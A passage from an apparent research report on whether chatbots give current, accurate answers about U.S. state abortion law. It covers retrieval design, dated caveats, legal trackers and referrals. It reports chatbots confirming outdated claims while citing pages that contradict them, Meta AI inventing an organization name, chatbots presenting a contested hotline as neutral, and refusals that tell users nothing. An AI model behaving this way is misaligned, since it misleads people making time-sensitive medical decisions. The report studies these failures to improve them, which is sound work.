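The paper's abstract gives the ordinary retrieval system's score as 70% instead of 66%, but the system beat both commercial tools at either figure. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often, sometimes because it found a law on a related topic. Its limit of 300 characters per question left little room to explain what counted. Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found.

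STARA's true accuracy may be higher than 83%. The researchers checked the 181 "yes" answers that had been marked wrong and found that 135 were right, because the government lawyers had missed the law. With those and other corrections, STARA's accuracy rises to 92%. The researchers did not check the commercial tools' errors as fully, so it is fairer to compare those tools with STARA's uncorrected 83%.

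Unemployment insurance differs from abortion law, and the benchmark did not test whether systems notice injunctions. Some of the errors would still matter for abortion:

- STARA reported a Michigan method for calculating benefits as current, although the text applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000. The provision is still in the code, so a filter based on versions would keep it. The system has to read the date inside the sentence.
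- It missed rules in Utah, Oregon and Nevada that exist only in regulations or agency policy. A search limited to abortion statutes could likewise miss Missouri's separate rule on plans for treating complications.
- Lexis+ AI changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. The sample is small, but it supports searching one state at a time.

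### Following the page over memory

A model may repeat the old rule even when the current one is in its search results. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested this in *Retrieved but Not Read* with 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, including company executives, athletes' clubs and drug labels.

In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was told that the date was August 8, 2026, and asked to check the claim that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results and opened none. It confirmed the claim and cited an outdated article on PayPal's site, though Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on March 1.

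Luna usually did better, answering 93.5% of simple open questions correctly with its own search tool. But in 53.6% of all cases where it searched, it relied on the short extracts in the results without opening a page. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six setups of other models identical search results. Answers based only on extracts were stale 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened.

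That difference could partly reflect harder questions, so the researchers also put the right page in the prompt. On 50 claims about athletes, Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 outdated ones when it had to find the page itself and none when the prompt included it. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, improved only from 16 errors to eight out of 49.

To examine the remaining failures, the researchers tracked which club three models ranked higher at each stage of processing. The prompt stated an athlete's old club and included a page naming the new one. In failed cases, two of the models picked up the new information and ranked the new club higher at first, but the old one overtook it in the final stages. This part of the study does not establish what caused the failures.

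Citations did not prevent these errors. When Luna and the other models cited a source for an outdated answer, 27 of 33 citations led to a page that contradicted the answer. A reader who opened the link could have caught the mistake, but the link would have made the answer look more trustworthy. Kale found a related problem in the models' own ratings, which became overconfident once search was available.

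### A retrieval design for abortion law

A system for abortion law would need to combine the German date filter with court orders, federal rules and checks on individual pages. One design has eight steps:

1. Search every time, even if the question seems easy.
2. Fix the state and the as-of date. The system asks for the state if the user hasn't given it. It uses today's date unless the question concerns a past event.
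3. Fetch the state's constitution, statutes and regulations on the point, keeping only text valid on that date. Read the text itself for start and end dates.
4. Search for court orders on each law found. Arrange them by date and work out which one controls enforcement now.
5. Fetch the federal rule if the question involves drugs or another federally regulated subject, along with any orders affecting it.
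6. Open each page in full and check its dates. Record when the publisher posted it, when it was last revised and what date each legal claim describes.
7. Resolve conflicts by legal authority first. A state constitution overrides a statute, and a stay can suspend an injunction. Use the date to choose between sources on the same point, and tell the user if the conflict remains.
8. Cite a page for every legal claim in the answer, and confirm that the page supports it.

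The order of authority in step 7 prevents the system from defaulting to the newest page. Step 8 addresses the contradictory citations that Walters and colleagues found.

### One question from Wisconsin

Suppose that on December 7, 2026, a user writes: "I'm eight weeks pregnant in Madison, Wisconsin. Can a doctor here prescribe abortion pills by video and mail them to me?"

The state is Wisconsin, and the answer must reflect the law as of December 7. The system has to establish whether abortion is legal there at eight weeks and whether state and federal rules each allow telehealth for it. The table shows what the system might find.

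| Source | What it supports | How the system should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress, mid-2023 | Wisconsin has a near-total ban | Reject, because the 2025 court ruling contradicts it |
| MS NOW, on the July 2025 ruling | The 1849 law does not ban abortion | Accept, and check for later rulings |
| Guttmacher, November 2026 | Wisconsin's limit is later than 18 weeks | Accept |
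| Urban Milwaukee, May 5, 2026 | State law requires in-person dispensing | Confirm in the statute and check for newer orders |
| Van Wagtendonk, September 10, 2026 | Planned Parenthood is challenging limits on at-home medication abortion | Search for any order in the case |
| CBS News, October 2026 | The Supreme Court's order still protects the FDA's current rules | Accept, and check for later rulings |

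Urban Milwaukee's *How Legal Decisions on Abortion Pill Access Could Impact Wisconsin* (2026) reports that doctors in the state must dispense mifepristone in person and that state law bars residents from getting abortion pills through telehealth visits. The federal orders of May 2026 therefore did not change what Wisconsin clinics could do. CBS News reported no change to the federal rules as of October.

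These sources don't conflict once the system separates state and federal law. The FDA permits telehealth, but a Wisconsin doctor must also follow the state's stricter rule. If the search finds no newer order, the answer could be:

"No. Abortion is legal in Wisconsin at eight weeks, but state law requires doctors to give you the pills in person. FDA rules allow mailing, but Wisconsin doctors must also follow state law. Planned Parenthood is challenging the state's limits in court, and I found no order blocking them."

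Each sentence would carry a link to its source and the date of that source.

This answer could still be wrong. The lawsuit is the most obvious risk, because a judge could block the in-person rule and the system might answer before any searchable page reported the ruling. The latest news report on the state restrictions is also almost three months old. If such a rule changed once every two years on average, the chance of a change in three months would be about 12%, and a pending lawsuit makes it higher.

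The system could also find a court order but get its scope wrong. The lawsuit challenges both the waiting period and the limits on at-home medication abortion. If a judge blocked only the waiting period, the answer above would still be correct, but a headline that a court had "blocked Wisconsin's abortion restrictions" could lead the model to wrongly answer yes.

If the user asked instead whether anyone would mail her the pills, "no" would be wrong. Urban Milwaukee also reports that clinicians in other states mail pills to Wisconsin residents under shield laws, and that these pills accounted for about a third of the state's abortions in the first half of 2025. The system would have to explain that out-of-state clinicians mail them even though Wisconsin restricts telehealth.

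Nobody appears to have tested a design like this on abortion law. In the German study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got the outcome wrong or refused on 13% to 17% of the post-cutoff questions, even though the statutes came with reliable dates and the system did not have to track injunctions.

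## Caveats that state a date

A chatbot that cannot search, or that searches and finds nothing current, can still tell the user how recent its information is. A caveat that states the date takes one sentence and needs no database of statutes or court orders. Its usefulness depends on whether the date is right and whether the user acts on the caveat.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose that on October 20, 2026, a user asks: "I'm eight weeks pregnant. Can I get abortion pills from a clinic in Missouri?" The chatbot answers only from its training data, which ends on January 31, 2026.

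The correct answer was yes, because of the June ruling on medication abortion that KSHB reported. The model's information dates from January, when Missouri clinics could offer procedures but no pills. It also includes that month's trial over the state's abortion restrictions and the November vote on repealing the abortion-rights amendment, both still pending.

| Type of answer | Example | What the user learns |
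|---|---|---|
| Generic disclaimer | "No. Clinics there offer procedures but not pills. I'm not a lawyer, so please consult one." | A wrong answer, with no sign that it is old |
| Dated caveat | "Not as of January 2026. My information ends there, and the rules may have changed since." | The answer is almost nine months old |
| Answer conditional on a pending event | "Not as of January 2026. A judge held a trial that month on Missouri's abortion restrictions, and a ruling could allow pills again." | What to look up |
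| Refusal | "I can't answer questions about abortion law." | Nothing |

The conditional answer helps most here. A search for the ruling would probably lead the user to the June decision. She has two weeks left before the ten-week limit of the FDA-approved regimen, and finding a lawyer could take most of that time.

If the chatbot had named the November vote, she would also have known when to check again. A patient with a December appointment would have had good reason to look up the result.

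A conditional answer covers only events that the model has information about. A dated caveat also covers events it has no information about, so a good answer would combine the two. A refusal contains no false statement, but the user may infer from it that pills are illegal.

### Whether a model can date its own knowledge

The argument for dated caveats has three premises: the model can correctly report its training cutoff, it can distinguish law that changes often from settled law, and the reader acts on the warning.

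The date in a caveat is often wrong if the model has to supply it. Pęzik and colleagues found a sharp drop in scores in 34 models. Of these, 21 gave a cutoff earlier than their last drop, and nine gave a later one.

| Model | Model's own answer | Developer's date | Last sharp drop in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | September 2022 | April 2024 | March 2024 |
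| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | April 2025 | July 2025 | January 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |

If the stated date is too early, users may discard correct information because it looks outdated. A date that is too late is more dangerous because users may trust information that is out of date. For example, if Llama 3.1 8B described its answer as current to December 2023, users could rely on it for nine months of events about which the model answered poorly.

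The company can put the cutoff in the model's instructions so the model doesn't have to guess, but the developer's date is still approximate. Kimi K2's last drop came six months before its stated cutoff, while *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may run a few months past the stated date. Effective cutoffs also vary by topic, so a single date can't fit them all.

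A caveat could instead name the latest relevant event the model can identify: "The last change I know of is a July 2025 court order that let Missouri clinics resume procedures." This doesn't require an accurate cutoff date, and the user can check what has happened since. The model could still get the event wrong or omit a later one that was in its training data. No known study has tested this kind of caveat.

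### Telling volatile law from settled law

To add caveats selectively, a model has to recognize which legal answers are at risk of being outdated, and the evidence on whether models can do this is discouraging. A model that put a date on every legal answer would not need this ability.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots rarely expressed doubt, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. The models tested are now old, and the study didn't concern law.

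Models adjust their warnings to how dangerous a question sounds, but this is a different skill from detecting when their answers are likely to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful. In the three-state abortion pilot, 76% of answers included advice to see a professional, but only 11% included hedging.

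Smaller models may also warn less. Pęzik and colleagues found that the larger Gemma 3 model declined to answer 46% of questions about events after its last drop, while the smallest version they tested declined 13%. People who run a model offline on their own computer often use a small one, and offline models can't search the web.

No known study has tested whether models can distinguish volatile abortion law from settled law. Until one does, a developer would do better to list in advance the subjects, such as abortion law, on which a model must include a date in every answer it gives from memory alone.

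### Whether readers act on the warning

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed experiment on the third premise, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer. Participants could use any source, and most also saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine. Half of those answers were wrong.

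One group saw plain answers. For two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

Participants who saw AI answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised that to 72.8%. General hedges raised it to 67.9%, but that increase was not statistically significant. People who saw no AI answers did best, at 74.2%, which may be partly because the AI was wrong half the time.

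The next table comes from an exploratory analysis within the two groups that saw hedges. It gives the share of questions that participants answered correctly.

| Wording of the hedge | AI's answer | Without hedge | With hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| First person | Right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| General | Wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| General | Right | 94.8% | 83.1% |

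Hedges helped people reject wrong answers, but about half still gave the wrong answer after a hedge. Hedges also led some people to reject right answers, especially when the hedge used the general wording. Participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the answers with first-person hedges, compared with 23% of the plain answers in the same group.

Participants' comments suggest why the wording mattered. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI system's own limits, compared with 7.4% in the general group. People who saw general hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. In an answer about abortion law, "It's unclear whether clinics can offer pills" suggests that the law itself is in doubt, while "My information ends in January 2026" correctly identifies the limits of the chatbot's knowledge as the source of the doubt.

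Later work supports a modest effect. According to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), several studies found that only some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on a model appropriately. A review of the evidence in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also reports that uncertain wording can change reliance in controlled experiments, but that citations can raise trust even when the source gives weak support. Zhou and colleagues found that users relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty.

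None of these experiments tested a dated caveat. A date might work better than "I'm not sure" because it gives the reader something specific to check. It might also work worse, because "as of January 2026" is easy to skim past. The participants in Kim and colleagues' study also had no personal stake in the answers. A pregnant patient might check more carefully, or might not have time to check.

### Disclaimers in medical answers

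Researchers have measured disclaimers more often in medicine than in law. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 common patient questions to models from five companies, three times each, between February and April 2025. They counted a disclaimer only when an answer included an explicit statement such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

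| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline is less steady than it looks, because the 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 57.2%, seems to account for most of the 2024 average. By 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers at all, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them in about 2% of answers.

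Sharma and colleagues also report that the disclaimer rate for questions about medical images fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which they class as a 2025 model and which gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type.

*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots advise people to see a medical professional. In July 2025, Reis and colleagues sent 227 real patient queries about undiagnosed symptoms to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Of the 908 answers, 97% gave this advice, and it grew more explicit as the cases became more urgent. GPT-4o did most of the rating, and its ratings showed moderate to substantial agreement with those of two doctors.

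The two studies suggest that models stopped describing their own limits but kept referring people to professionals. Newer results are less consistent. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included health disclaimers in every text answer about back pain, but in none of their answers to questions with images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. The rate seems to depend on the task, the prompt and the definition of a disclaimer, so the fall to 0.97% does not establish that chatbots have stopped warning people.

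These studies also barely address outdated information. An answer could include both "I am not a doctor" and "see your doctor" without stating that it relies on guidance from two years ago.

### What developers tell their models

A system prompt is standing text that a company places at the start of a conversation. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 1, 2026), Anthropic tells Claude to answer legal questions with factual information instead of "confident recommendations", and to note that "it isn't a lawyer or financial advisor". The prompt also includes the line "Disclaimers and caveats are brief, with most of the response on the main answer."

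The legal instruction therefore calls for a generic disclaimer and does not mention how recent the law is. A date would still fit within the brevity rule, since "as of January 2026" is four words.

According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company uses the published text in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses when search is on, and updates to the prompt do not apply to products that other companies build through its API. A legal or health app built on Claude could therefore follow different rules.

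PromptLayer's *What we can learn from Anthropic's System prompt updates* (2025), a software vendor's blog post, reports that many of Anthropic's earlier system prompts stated an explicit cutoff date. One version also had Claude warn users about possible fabrication only when the information was "very obscure". A state's abortion limit is not obscure, so that rule would not have produced a warning about Missouri.

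OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The blogger thezvi lists the headings of the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. They include "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which developers can override, and "Express uncertainty", which is a guideline, a weaker kind of default. Neither heading distinguishes doubt about the law from doubt about whether the model's information is current.

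### Objections to caveats

People may learn to ignore caveats that appear on every answer. If 97% of answers include advice to see a professional, that advice cannot help readers tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment saw only eight questions in one sitting, so it does not show how people respond after a hundred hedged answers. The best solution is to use caveats selectively and make them specific. A sentence about a January trial in Missouri is harder to dismiss as boilerplate than "laws may change", though nobody has tested whether readers keep noticing such sentences over time.

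A caveat can also excuse a wrong answer. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study thought that the system expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Dates make this problem worse, because "not as of January 2026" is a true statement about January even when the user asked about October. Testers should compare the answer with the law on the day of the question and record the caveat separately. A company that can connect its chatbot to a search tool should not get credit for adding a date instead.

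The most serious objection to these caveats is that doubt about whether care is legal can deter people from seeking lawful care. No known study has measured whether chatbot caveats deter people from seeking abortions. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who added hedges to correct AI answers. People who saw the hedges answered correctly less often, by 3 percentage points with first-person wording and almost 12 with general wording. Those who saw first-person hedges also reported less desire to use the system again.

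Careful wording can reduce this risk but not remove it. If the user had asked whether abortion was legal in Missouri at all, a good answer on October 20 would have been, "Yes, until viability, as of January 2026. A vote on November 3 could change that." This answers her question first and limits the doubt to one event on one date. A vaguer answer, such as "Abortion law in Missouri is complicated and changing," would tell her less and give her more reason to give up or leave the state.

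### When to add a caveat

A caveat is worth adding when the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it causes. Let p be the chance that the law has changed since the model's effective cutoff, which depends on how often that law changes and how much time has passed. Let H be the harm from acting on a stale answer and D the harm from doubting a correct one. If a caveat rescues a share s of readers when the answer is stale, and misleads a share d when it is correct, the chatbot should add it when:

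p × s × H > (1 − p) × d × D

Kim and colleagues' results for first-person hedges give rough values of 8.4% for s and 3% for d. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the caveat is worth adding once p passes 3 / (3 + 8.4), or about 26%. If acting on a stale answer does three times as much harm as doubting a correct one, the threshold falls to about 11%.

The table converts these thresholds into the time since the effective cutoff after which an answer should carry a caveat.

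| How often the law changes on average | Equal harm | Stale answer three times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 3 years | 13 months |
| Once in two years | 7 months | 3 months |
| Twice a year | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |

These times are illustrative, because s and d come from undated hedges on medical questions. Even so, they suggest that most answers about state abortion law given from memory alone need a caveat. Claude Sonnet 4 was released about four months after its stated cutoff. If a law changes every two years and a stale answer is three times as harmful, the model's answers about that law would have needed a caveat from the day of its release.

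Doubting a correct answer is sometimes more harmful than trusting an outdated one. A patient two days from her state's limit could lose the chance of a lawful abortion if a caveat makes her hesitate. Under the formula, a large D is a reason to omit the caveat, but an outdated answer could harm her just as much. The chatbot should search for the current law if it can, and otherwise include a quick way to check it with the caveat.

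A known pending event should override the arithmetic, because an average rate of change is a poor guide to a law that a court is about to rule on. The next table applies the rule to memory-only answers.

| Question | Risk of change | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the U.S. Constitution protect a right to abortion? | Low, with one reversal since 1973 | Nothing |
| How far into pregnancy is abortion legal in Wyoming? | High, with at least two changes between March and May 2026 | A date and the pending litigation |
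| Do FDA rules let a provider mail mifepristone? | High, with an appeal and an FDA review unfinished in late November 2026 | A date and both pending events |
| Can a Louisiana nurse keep misoprostol on an unlocked cart? | Moderate, with a lawsuit against the Act still pending when last reported in September 2025 | A date, and advice to ask the hospital pharmacy before a delivery |

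## Referral to legal trackers and helplines

Referring users to a legal tracker or helpline gives them somewhere to look for the current law, whereas a caveat that the answer may be out of date leaves them to find it themselves. The referral helps only if the chatbot names a current source that fits the question, the link works and the user follows it.

### Four trackers on one state

Missouri is a good test of whether trackers are current because its abortion law has changed so often since 2024. As of December 2026, the state's abortion limit is viability. Voters kept that limit on November 3 by rejecting a repeal (Kellogg, 2026, *Missourians reject Amendment 3, keeping abortion legal in the state*).

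The table compares four trackers. The Center for Reproductive Rights and Guttmacher support abortion rights, KFF is a health-policy research organization, and Americans United for Life opposes abortion.

| Tracker | How it sorts states | Date shown | Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Reproductive Rights | Five categories, from "Expanded Access" to "Illegal" | June 2026, on its map | "Protected" |
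| Guttmacher | By limit in its table, and in seven grades on its map | November 2026, on its table | Viability |
| KFF | Five groups, by limit | August 10, 2026, with a newer version dated November 16 | At or near viability (August) |
| Americans United for Life | By individual law, with a key for laws on hold because of litigation | None | "Illegal", except in a medical emergency |

KFF, Guttmacher's table and the Center for Reproductive Rights' *After Roe Fell* agree about Missouri but describe it differently. The first two give the state's limit. *After Roe Fell* labels the state "Protected", which means that state law protects the right to abortion but access has limitations.

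Americans United for Life differs because its page is out of date. The page notes that the 2024 amendment passed but still lists abortion as illegal except in a medical emergency. A state court struck down that ban on June 18, 2026, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Missouri*. The Americans United for Life page also lists Mike Parson as governor, though he left office in January 2025.

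Supporters of abortion rights can also leave old versions of their trackers online. In January 2026, an older printable version of Guttmacher's *State Bans on Abortion Throughout Pregnancy* still listed Missouri as banning abortion from conception. The current table has the same title, so a chatbot could name the right document but link to the wrong version.

A recent date does not guarantee that every entry is current. In November, KFF still gave Wyoming's blocked six-week limit, which was already out of date in its August version. KFF names five states with six-week bans, while Guttmacher and an ABC News count in The Pulse of NH both give four. KFF's separate *Abortion Policy* table is dated January 6, 2026, before Wyoming had passed the six-week law.

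The Center for Reproductive Rights says it updates its map "as changes occur". The map is dated June 2026, but the Center edited its Missouri page later, since that page cites a state website that staff consulted on July 24. A copy of the page from October 24 described the November vote as still to come, which was correct then but would have been out of date ten days later unless the Center changed it.

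### Choosing a tracker for the question

The Center's Missouri page is more useful to someone who wants abortion pills than a gestational limit in weeks. It explains that the ruling of June 18, 2026, lets patients take the pills at home, but only after an in-person visit to confirm the stage of pregnancy and rule out an ectopic pregnancy. The court struck down the 72-hour waiting period, but only physicians may provide abortions.

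Under the heading "Bans in Effect", the same page lists the ban after viability, the in-person requirement and a ban on one abortion method. A chatbot that retrieved the heading without the list might wrongly answer that Missouri bans abortion.

Guttmacher is the better choice for exceptions. The Center doesn't list them in detail on its map because it considers them too hard to use. Guttmacher's table shows that West Virginia's ban allows abortion after rape up to eight weeks after fertilization for adults and 14 weeks for minors. Guttmacher also warns that an exception does not ensure that a provider is available. A rape victim in West Virginia needs both facts, and the category "Illegal" doesn't include them.

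Someone in Puerto Rico or Guam would need the Center's tool, which includes the five most populous U.S. territories as well as the states, because Guttmacher's table covers only the states and Washington, D.C.

### Trackers, clinic finders and helplines

A tracker summarizes the law for everyone in a state, a clinic finder helps people find a provider, and a legal helpline advises a person on her own case. The ACLU of Missouri recommends AbortionFinder, a directory from Power to Decide, for finding a provider, and the Repro Legal Helpline, run by If/When/How, for legal information or advice.

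| Question | Kind of source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How far into pregnancy is abortion legal in Missouri? | Legal tracker | Guttmacher's table |
| Which clinic near me has appointments? | Clinic finder | AbortionFinder or I Need an A |
| I'm 16 and can't tell my parents. What can I do? | Legal helpline | Repro Legal Helpline |
| Is this much cramping normal after the pills? | Medical hotline | M+A Hotline, where volunteer clinicians answer |

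According to the Center's page, a minor in Missouri needs the consent of a parent, a guardian or a judge, and a parent who consents must notify the other parent. The 16-year-old can learn this rule from the page, but a lawyer can explain how to ask a judge and what risks she faces at home. A clinic finder might direct her to a clinic that cannot treat her until she has that consent.

Some referrals lead to another chatbot. Guttmacher directs people who need an abortion to Charley, a nonprofit chatbot with information on how and where to get care. Ensley reports in *Yikes, An Anti-Abortion AI Chatbot Wants to Talk To “Abortion Minded Women”* that Choose Life Marketing has launched a chatbot called Olive for pregnancy centers that oppose abortion. No known study has tested whether either chatbot describes current law, so users referred to one of them may still get outdated information.

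### The hotline study

The most direct test of chatbot referrals concerned a medical treatment. Campaign for Accountability's *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical “Abortion Pill Reversal”* tested ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode, Meta AI, Grok and Perplexity in August 2025. The researchers used the free versions without logging in and asked each system two questions in separate sessions: whether a user could "reverse" an abortion pill, and whether someone who had already taken mifepristone could still change her mind. They replied only when a system offered more information, which happened in two of the ten sessions.

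"Reversal" means taking the hormone progesterone after mifepristone to try to continue the pregnancy. Heartbeat International, which opposes abortion, runs a hotline for women who want to try it. Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group critical of such organizations, cites a 2023 review that found no significant increase in continuing pregnancies compared with mifepristone alone. Supporters rely on a 2018 report on 754 patients with a claimed success rate of 48%. Critics object that the report had no comparison group and included only women whose pregnancies were still viable after mifepristone.

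| Finding | Answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Gave Heartbeat's hotline number | 7 |
| Gave Heartbeat's number and no other | 5 |
| Gave any other phone number | 2 |
| Mentioned that many pregnancies continue after mifepristone alone | 1 |

All five systems gave the hotline at least once. The figures imply that every answer with a phone number included Heartbeat's, since the two that gave another number must be the two that gave both. The other three answers contained no number.

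Ten answers are too few to give a precise rate. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 70% would run from about 40% to 89%. The first question asked about reversal, and someone who asks that may want the service Heartbeat offers, so giving the number was not in itself a mistake. The stronger criticism is that some answers presented the hotline as a neutral medical service. In reply to the second question, which doesn't mention reversal, Perplexity gave the number without noting any controversy.

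Meta AI attributed the hotline to a "National Association of Abortion Reversal", which does not exist. The number worked, so the answer would have passed a test that checked only whether the contact details were valid.

These results do not measure whether chatbots state the law correctly. Nine states required doctors to tell abortion patients about reversal when Campaign for Accountability wrote its report, but the researchers did not ask about those laws. The results do bear on the second condition for a useful referral, because a chatbot can pass on a working contact without checking who runs it or whether it suits the question.

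Campaign for Accountability attributes the results to the volume of text online. It estimates that more than 500 pregnancy centers promote reversal on their websites, while only a few medical organizations have published rebuttals. Abortion, Every Day relays a similar explanation from openDemocracy, which found that health organizations have less incentive to make their pages easy for algorithms to find. Neither group tested this explanation. If it is right, a chatbot could also draw on a heavily copied legal page over a better maintained one.

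An earlier test by the same watchdog dealt more directly with the law, covering Arizona, Florida and Wisconsin, which require an ultrasound before an abortion. Google's AI Overviews cited pregnancy centers and framed the scans as a way to make informed choices, according to The Star's *Google's AI Overviews echo anti-abortion messaging, report finds* (2025). The watchdog objected to the sources and framing, and The Star doesn't report that the summaries misstated the ultrasound rules.

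### Whether the link works

A working link may not show the law. In April 2026, Guttmacher's overview of abortion laws displayed only a notice that staff were updating it and a suggestion to use the interactive map. A user who followed the link would only have had to open the map as well, but a chatbot that stopped at the notice would have had nothing to check its answer against.

Guttmacher's map page fills in each state's policies when someone opens it in a browser. A plain-text copy of the page has blank template fields where the state's name and laws should be, so a chatbot that read only the text would miss the Missouri policies that a person could read there.

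Kelly Baden of Guttmacher told Salon that her colleagues now consider how AI tools will summarize their map updates when they write them. That could help chatbots read new entries, but it would not correct old copies of the pages or what a model learned from them.

A chatbot answering from memory can also name a tracker without having read its current page. An April 2024 copy of the Center's Missouri page lists the state as "Illegal", which was right at the time. A model trained on that copy might repeat the status in December 2026 and cite the Center, although the Center now lists Missouri as "Protected".

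### How often people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is the best available evidence on whether people open the sources in AI answers. Pew used March 2025 browsing records from 900 U.S. adults who had agreed to app tracking. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% produced an AI summary.

| What users did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
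|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

At that rate, about ten of every 1,000 people who read an outdated summary would open one of its sources. But the figure covers all subjects, and someone planning an abortion has more reason to check than someone looking up trivia.

Pew may also have missed some clicks. It repeated the searches in April to see which summaries appeared, so some users may have seen different links in March. It recorded only the first three links in each summary, and most summaries cited three or more.

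The difference between 8% and 15% does not prove that summaries made people click less. Google shows summaries more often for questions and long searches, and people may behave differently after those searches anyway.

A link at the end of a sentence is a weaker prompt than direct advice such as "check this page before you travel". No known study has measured how often people follow such advice from a chatbot. Plan C and I Need an A receive visitors from AI assistants, so some people do follow referrals, but these visits don't show what share do.

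### Complaints from both sides

If/When/How, I Need an A and the Digital Defense Fund advise people to go directly to specialist organizations instead of asking AI. They report that ChatGPT recommended a pregnancy center when they asked how to get an abortion in Texas. These centers encourage women to continue their pregnancies and do not provide abortions.

The three groups also argue that a chatbot cannot assess personal legal risk, which may depend on immigration status or relationships, and that enforcement can differ from the written law. These are good reasons to call a lawyer about one's own case, but weaker reasons to avoid asking a chatbot for a state's week limit, which a system with search can find in a date-stamped tracker. The groups also have an interest in this advice because they recommend their own services. Rebecca Nall of I Need an A still recommends skipping ChatGPT, but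 told Salon that AI answers have been improving.

Opponents of abortion object to chatbots referring users to abortion providers. A writer for Students for Life asked ChatGPT how to get an abortion in Alabama, and it listed names, phone numbers and websites for out-of-state clinics and pill suppliers. She argues that chatbots should instead direct users to pregnancy centers, prenatal care, adoption services and support for parents.

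The writer says ChatGPT told her that abortion was not legally available in Alabama, but also presented mail-order pills as a legal option. If so, the answer was too simple, because other states' shield laws do not change Alabama's ban.

Le Mahieu (2025) objects in *Read ChatGPT's Chilling Instructions To Young Girl Seeking Covert Abortion* that ChatGPT told supposed minors how to get pills without their parents' knowledge and disparaged pregnancy centers. An answer to a minor that omits her state's parental consent rules is legally incomplete, whatever one thinks of those rules.

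MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media watchdog, complains that chatbots recommended Planned Parenthood to people asking about pregnancy centers and described it as "unbiased". The objection to that word is fair, because Planned Parenthood provides abortions and campaigns for abortion rights. MRC also reports that ChatGPT promised to stop making such referrals. That promise is weak evidence that the referrals will stop, because a reply in one conversation does not retrain the model for other users.

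Both sides' examples show that chatbots have given people a contact that did not match their question, without explaining who ran it. Each side took its examples from its own chats, so they don't show which kind of referral is more common.

### What an even-handed referral looks like

Pairing every source with one from the other side can make outdated information look like a disagreement about the law. For Missouri's limit, the user would see Guttmacher's current entry next to the outdated one from Americans United for Life, and the two would differ mostly because of the second page's age.

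It is fairer for the chatbot to apply the same test to every legal source, checking that the page shows a date, cites the statute or court order, and distinguishes laws in effect from laws on hold. A tracker from either side of the abortion debate could pass. Ballotpedia's *Abortion regulations by state* is another option for users who distrust advocacy groups, and a court's own order is better still when the answer depends on one.

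For services, the referral should match what the user asked for:

- A user who wants an abortion needs a clinic finder and a clear statement of her state's law.
- A user who wants to continue her pregnancy needs prenatal care and practical support, which may include a pregnancy center.
- A user who hasn't decided needs to know about both, including which organizations provide abortions and which oppose them.

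A short label is enough in each case, such as "a pregnancy center that does not provide abortions" or "a clinic finder from a group that supports abortion rights".

This would not satisfy everyone. Students for Life objects to directing users in states with bans to pill suppliers at all, while If/When/How objects when an answer leaves out pills by mail. They disagree about what a chatbot should help people do, but an accurate statement of the law and honest labels would improve the answer under either policy.

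### Referral alone or an answer as well

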